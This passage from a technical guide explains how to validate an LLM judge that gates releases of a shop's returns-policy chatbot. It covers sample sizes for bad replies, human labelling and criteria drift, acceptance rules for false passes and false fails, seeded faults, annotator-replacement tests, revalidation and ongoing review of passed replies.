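4. Have people label the rest without seeing the judge's verdicts.
5. Tune the judge on some of the labels and lock the others away.
6. Write down how many errors the judge may make on the locked set.
7. Run that final check once.
8. Keep checking a sample of passes after the gate goes live.

The shop will use the test to decide whether to stop a release because the bot gives the wrong return period or invents a condition, so it should validate the test's final verdict, after the code check, the judge calls and any retries. Validating only the judge would miss the code check's mistakes, such as passing "You no longer have 30 days".

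### Why 1,000 replies may not be enough

Suppose 1% of the bot's replies are bad. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 990 good replies and 10 bad ones. The good replies are enough to estimate the judge's specificity to within about 1.4 percentage points. But if the judge catches nine of the ten bad replies, its sensitivity could be from about 56% to nearly 100%.

A sample of mostly correct outputs makes a lenient judge look excellent. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that recognized correct outputs more than 96% of the time but were poor at catching bad ones.

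People would have to label about 6,000 randomly sampled replies to find 60 bad ones. The shop can find bad replies faster in customer complaints and old versions of the bot, or produce them by running the bot with part of the policy missing. It shouldn't take them only from replies the judge has failed, because the judge would then appear to catch nearly everything. It should also leave the added replies out of any estimate of the bot's pass rate, since they make failures look more common than they are.

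### Who labels the replies, and how

Google's *Build an expert judge*, part of a course for web developers, recommends having experts label 30 to 50 samples as pass or fail and write a reason for each. With one expert, the judge inherits that person's biases. Two experts can reveal disagreements, and three can settle them by majority vote.

To save experts' time, the course also suggests that a lone expert can check whether the rubric is stable by relabelling a random 10% of the samples a week later, without seeing the earlier labels. But 10% of 50 samples is only five, so relabelling 20 or more would be a better test.

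The course also makes a riskier suggestion, which is to have a language model draft the labels and reasons and have experts correct them. This is faster, but an unsure expert may leave the draft unchanged. If the judge wrote the drafts, its later agreement with the experts would partly measure how willing they were to correct them. For the final check, people should label each reply using only the policy and the rubric.

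### Criteria drift

People often don't know exactly what they want until they have read some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. Their tool, EvalGen, uses a language model to suggest criteria and write several candidate checks for each, as code or judge prompts. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match those grades.

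Nine practitioners tried it on a program that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two, for example, began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of these two also said twice that they were giving a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

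The study was small, with one main task and at most 40 minutes per person, so it can't show how common drift is or whether criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them.

Checks chosen to match a few grades also weren't accurate enough to block a release. In a separate test with 16 graded outputs per task, the checks chosen for product descriptions caught 73% of the bad outputs but wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On medical transcripts, they caught only 33% of the bad outputs. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a current tool might well do better.

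In later guidance, Google tells experts to read each other's reasons wherever they disagree, rewrite the rubric, and repeat until their kappa is at least 0.61. They give the rubric to the judge only after reaching that threshold. In their study of ambiguous ratings, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues note that discussion cannot resolve some disagreements, because both verdicts are reasonable.

The shop could start by labelling about 30 replies. If the labellers decide halfway through that "about a month" should fail, they should add this to the rubric and relabel the earlier replies. They should do this even if their agreement is high, because two people can change their minds in the same direction. If the rubric changes again while they are labelling the final set, they have to relabel that set too.

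### How many bad replies are enough?

Suppose the judge passes a share p of bad replies. The chance that it makes no false passes among b independent bad replies is:

chance of no false passes = (1 − p)^b

A judge that passes 5% of bad replies has a 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, chance of rejecting all 60 bad replies in a test. Rejecting all 60 therefore rules out a false-pass rate above about 5% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 4%. If a judge makes no errors on b bad replies, the upper limit on its false-pass rate at the same confidence is roughly 3 ÷ b.

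The table lists how many bad replies a team needs in order to show, with the same confidence, that the false-pass rate is below a chosen limit.

| False passes seen | Limit of 10% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A test that uses a small set of replies and allows no errors will often reject a good judge. A judge with a true false-pass rate of 1% would classify 60 bad replies without an error only 55% of the time. If the team uses 124 bad replies and allows two errors, the same judge is accepted 87% of the time, and the upper limit on the false-pass rate is still 5%.

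These numbers apply only if the bad replies are separate examples of mistakes the bot really makes. Sixty versions of "You have 14 days" are closer to one example than to 60. Judging 20 replies three times each doesn't give 60 examples either.

The shop also needs a limit on false fails. If the judge wrongly failed 0.5% of good replies, a gate with 20 tests would block a good bot in about 10% of runs. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 600 good replies with no false fails. The shop can settle for weaker evidence here, because a developer will look into a false fail that stops a release, while a false pass goes unnoticed. A reasonable precaution is to run the gate for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and count the false fails.

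The acceptance rule might then allow at most two false passes among 124 bad replies and three false fails among 300 good ones. Three false fails would put the false-fail rate below about 2.6%. The shop should report the results with intervals. For example, one miss among the 124 bad replies is a sensitivity of 99.2%, with a 95% interval from about 95.6% to nearly 100%.

### Why the final set can be used only once

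Tuning a rubric until it handles every labelled reply shows only that it handles those replies. The final check therefore needs labelled replies that were not used for tuning or as examples in the judge's prompt. Near-duplicates should be kept in the same set, or the final check will repeat questions the developer has already tuned for.

Trying several judges on the final set also makes it a weaker check. A judge with a false-pass rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 bad replies by luck. If the team tries ten such judges and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one catches all 60 is 38%. After a failed check, the team can add that set to its tuning data, but it needs newly labeled replies for the next attempt.

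In its course, Google recommends a final set of only 15 to 20 samples, which is too small for a release gate. Even if ten of 20 samples are bad and the judge catches all ten, its true sensitivity (recall) could be as low as 74%. Google also recommends 100% recall for toxic mottos, but a judge that catches all five in a set could have a true recall as low as 55%.

The course's stress test does not solve this either. It resamples the labelled set ten times and checks how much the scores vary. If the judge caught every bad sample in the set, it will catch every one in each resample, so the variation will be zero however small the set is.

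### Seeded faults

The shop can make some of its test replies by editing a good one, so that it knows what should happen to the verdict.

| Change | Reply | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | You can return an unused jacket within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. | pass |
| wrong period | You can return an unused jacket within 14 days of delivery for a full refund. | fail |
| invented fee | You can return an unused jacket within 30 days of delivery for a refund minus a $5 fee. | fail |
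| wording | You have thirty days from delivery to send back an unused jacket for a full refund. | pass |
| layout | the original words, in a bulleted list | pass |

Both kinds of edit are necessary because a judge that fails everything would catch both faults, and one that passes everything would accept both harmless changes. As with the tests for bias, the shop should run each version several times to allow for chance.

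A language model can write such edits, as in the Judge Reliability Harness, but people should check them. Dev and colleagues accepted all of the model's edits to short texts and essays unchanged, but they had to correct most of the faulty agent transcripts.

Seeded faults are better for rejecting a judge than for accepting one. At MagicSchool, Rohlfs and colleagues found that 8 of the 21 original evaluators missed some of the deliberately obvious failures. A perfect score on such a set is much weaker evidence that a judge will catch the mistakes a real bot makes.

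Seeded faults can be easier to catch than natural ones because an edited reply may contradict itself. If someone changes "30 days" to "14 days" but leaves "you have a whole month" in the next sentence, the judge can spot the conflict without checking the policy. A bot that misreads the policy is more likely to be wrong consistently. A larger problem is that seeded faults include only those someone thought to plant. The bot might answer a question about a gift with the rules for exchanges, which a list of wrong periods and invented fees would not cover. The shop should report sensitivity to seeded and natural faults separately, and apply its acceptance rule to the natural ones where it can find enough of them.

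### Can the judge replace a human annotator?

Some researchers ask whether a judge is as good as one more person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, have at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time. On each item, it checks whether the judge or the missing person agrees better with the others, and counts a draw in favor of both. The judge beats that person if:

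judge's share of wins and draws > person's share of wins and draws − ε

The margin ε allows for the judge being cheaper than human annotators. It is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The difference must also be statistically significant. The judge passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed the test with some prompt. The standard version of the test can still accept a useless judge when failures are rare. Suppose three people label 100 replies and all agree that 95 are good and 5 are bad. A judge that labels every reply good has a share of 0.95, while each person has a share of 1.00. That 0.05 gap is small enough for the test to accept the judge against all three people, even with the strictest margin. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for imbalanced labels, and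 a team whose bot rarely fails should use it.

A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), deals with this by correcting for chance. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a panel of three human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by at most 10%. In the shop's example, the judge that passes everything would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.48, so it would fail.

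The new test also works when different people label different items, as they did in 11 of the study's 20 datasets. About 100 items were often enough. Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed with the default prompt and 95 passed when each judge used its best prompt. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on someone else's data is weak support for using the same model on the shop's replies.

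Both tests suit a team that would otherwise hire another annotator. A release gate needs a limit on false passes, but neither test sets one because neither distinguishes false passes from false fails.

### What other protocols check

Norman and colleagues end their comparison of 21 judges with what they call a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. It has five steps:

1. Report a chance-corrected measure such as kappa beside any raw agreement.
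2. Show pairs in both orders and report position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, without caching.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The last step would stop Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were very consistent but strongly favored one position. But the protocol sets no minimum kappa. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of only 0.283 on JudgeBench, but its position bias was 0.057, so it would break none of the numerical limits. For a pass/fail test, which has no pairs to swap, the protocol consists mostly of reporting kappa and repeating the runs.

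*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google published similar advice on auditing judges in October 2026. Google recommends that teams score the same output several times, compare the judge with human experts using chance-corrected measures, and run at least two judge models on each output. Large swings between runs suggest that the rubric is too vague, and a growing gap between the models can warn of a problem before any person has looked.

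Disagreement between two models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because models make many of the same mistakes. Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated (*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*).

The table applies the rules to two poor judges, assuming three people agree on every label. One judge passes all 100 replies it grades, 5 of which are bad. The other passes all 50 good replies it grades and 10 of the 50 bad ones.

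| Rule | Passes everything | Misses 10 of 50 bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test, standard version, ε = 0.2 | accepts | accepts |
| AltRA-Test | rejects | rejects |
| Minimum Viable Validation Protocol | reports a kappa of 0, no minimum | reports a kappa of 0.8, no minimum |
| The shop's limit of two false passes | rejects | rejects |

This judge would let through one in five bad replies, despite its kappa of 0.8. The shop should decide whether to use a judge for the return-period gate by its own limits on false passes and false fails. The other methods can help it choose which judges to test.

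### When to validate again

The labels belong to the replies, so the shop can reuse many of them when the judge changes.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Judge model, version, prompt or settings | judge the labelled replies again |
| Threshold | recompute both error rates from the saved scores |
| Return policy, or what the rubric requires | relabel the affected replies, then judge them again |
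| Language, product or kind of question | label new replies of that kind |
| The bot | label a fresh sample, because its mistakes may look different |

The bot belongs in this table because a new version can cause criteria drift again. Shankar and colleagues point out that any change to the system can produce outputs that make people rethink what they want. A bot that starts answering in Spanish, for instance, raises questions of tone that didn't come up when the rubric covered only English.

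Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. They couldn't measure the effect because they ran all their tests within five weeks. The shop can watch for such updates by judging the same 60 labelled replies every night, with caching off. It should pick replies on which the judge has always given the same verdict. If an update changes 5% of such verdicts, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 will change. This check would have given early warning of an upgrade like the one that cut a MagicSchool team's pass rate overnight.

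To trace a change, the team needs a record of every verdict:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T02:10:00Z",
  "question_id": "return-jacket-01",
  "bot_version": "bot-118",
  "reply": "You have thirty days from the day it arrives.",
  "judge_requested": "judge-model",
  "judge_returned": "judge-model-2026-11",
  "rubric_version": 7,
  "settings": {"temperature": 0, "threshold": null},
  "raw_answers": [],
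  "decided_by": "code",
  "retries": 0,
  "verdict": "pass",
  "human_label": null
}
```

The provider can return a more specific model name than the one the shop requested. The raw answers let the team tell a judge's mistake from an error in the code that read the judge's answer. In this example the list is empty because code decided the verdict, and the judge fields apply only to replies that reach a judge.

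### Why people should keep reading passes

If people review only the replies that the judge fails, they will find its false fails but none of its false passes. The judge will look more accurate than it is, and the shop will learn about missed failures from its customers.

Suppose the bot writes 10,000 replies in a month, and the same test passes 9,500 and fails 500. People check a random 100 of the fails and find that 60 are actually bad, which suggests about 300 bad replies among the fails. They also check a random 300 of the passes and find 3 bad ones, or 1%, which suggests the test missed about 95 bad replies among the 9,500 it passed.

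estimated sensitivity = 300 ÷ (300 + 95) = 76%

With only three bad replies in the sample of 300, the true number of missed failures could be anywhere from about 20 to 275. That puts sensitivity between 52% and 94%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 300 failures the judge caught. The shop can narrow this range by combining monthly samples, as long as neither the bot nor the judge has changed.

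The sample must be large enough to be likely to include a false pass. If 1% of passes are false, a random sample of 60 passes has a 45% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The shop could review about 75 passes a week, mixed with fails and with the verdicts hidden, so that reviewers don't expect every pass to be good. It can also review extra passes where mistakes seem likely, such as those on new topics or those a second judge disagrees with, but it should leave these out of its estimate of the false-pass rate.

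The team should also decide beforehand how to respond to a false pass. After a single one, the team can add the reply to the tuning set and search for similar replies. If the estimated sensitivity falls below an agreed limit, a person should approve each release until the judge passes a new final check.
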